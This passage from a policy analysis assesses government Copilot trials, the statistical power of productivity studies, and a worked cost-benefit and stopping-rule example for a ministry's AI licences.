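The observed test at the Department for Business and Trade had a similar pattern. Copilot users summarized reports much faster and better but analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, although users had reported time savings for data analysis in the diaries. The test had 11 people and no random assignment, so it would prove little on its own, but together with the Irish result it is a good reason not to rely on users' impressions.

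The Irish trial still used test questions with a 60-minute limit, and participants timed themselves. It shows what the tool did to those tasks and not whether the bank got more done in a month. That is much harder to detect. Suppose a clerk in the benefits office decides 40 claims a week, and clerks typically differ from that average by 10 (the standard deviation). With *n* clerks in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is

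1.96 × 10 × √(2 / *n*)

With 200 clerks in each group, the margin of error is about 2 claims a week. Saving 20 minutes of a 7.5-hour day frees 4.4 percent of a clerk's time. If a quarter of that time goes into claims, output rises by 1.1 percent, or 0.44 claims a week. Reducing the margin to 0.44 would take about 4,000 clerks in each group, or about 800 if the office had recorded each clerk's output beforehand and that explained 80 percent of the variation between clerks. A single office will rarely have that many, so governments should pool trials across offices or test AI on one task where the effect should be large.

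### From minutes saved to money

In an invented example, a ministry buys 10,000 licences, and users report in a survey that the tool saves them 20 minutes a day. Multiplying the two gives 3,333 hours a day, the figure that would probably appear in a press release. But only 40 percent of licensed staff use the tool on a given day, which reduces the saving to 1,333 hours. If a quarter of that time goes into useful work, the gain is 333 hours a day, a tenth of the original figure.

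The ministry then has to compare those hours with the costs of using the tool. Copilot's enterprise version costs US$30 per user per month, according to the OECD. The table assumes 220 working days, staff time worth US$40 an hour, two hours of training per person, and 50 hours a day for colleagues to check a sample of the AI's work. It also assumes that the same 4,000 people use the tool each day, and that the 20 minutes already exclude the time they spend checking their own results.

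| First year, US$ million | 10,000 licences | Licences for the 4,000 users only |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 333 useful hours a day | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| Licences | 3.60 | 1.44 |
| Training | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Checking | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Gain or loss | –1.91 | +0.73 |

The tool loses money with 10,000 licences but makes money with 4,000, because the ministry no longer pays for people who don't use it. To break even, the ministry would have to turn 41 percent of the saved time into useful work with 10,000 licences, but only 19 percent with 4,000.

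That share is the least certain number in the calculation, and none of the four evaluations measured it. The ministry could estimate it by comparing finished claims, overtime and backlogs in teams with and without the tool. Surveying people about what they did with the time is a weak substitute.

A break-even figure can also look easier to reach than it is. The OECD reports that the Australian Treasury estimated a licence would pay for itself if a mid-level official moved 13 minutes a week to higher-value tasks. If only a quarter of saved time becomes useful, the official has to save 52 minutes to get those 13. If, in addition, only 40 percent of licence holders use the tool, each user has to save 130 minutes a week to cover the cost of all the licences, before any other costs are counted. That is 26 minutes a day, the same saving British users reported.

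### When to stop

The ministry should choose a review date and a minimum result before launch, while nobody's reputation depends on the project. A review after six months would give staff time to learn the tool. The review should consider only future costs and benefits, which excludes the US$0.8 million for training because it cannot be recovered. Even with training excluded, keeping all 10,000 licences would lose the ministry another US$1.1 million in the second year.

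The ministry could cut back in stages, first withdrawing licences from people who haven't used them for a month, then telling staff not to use the tool for tasks where tests found worse results. Excluding training, the remaining 4,000 licences and the checking cost US$1.88 million a year, so the ministry breaks even if 16 percent of the saved time becomes useful work. If, after another six months, the whole plausible range for that share is still below 16 percent, the ministry should cancel the remaining licences. If the range includes 16 percent, it needs a larger trial before it buys more.

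Ministries needn't decide every case on financial grounds. The Department for Business and Trade found that neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with Copilot than other staff, and one user with a hearing disability could finally relax in meetings because the tool kept a record. A ministry could reasonably keep licences for such staff even if the average licence doesn't pay for itself. It should also withdraw a tool that saves a lot of money if wrong decisions about claimants rise above the limit it set before launch.
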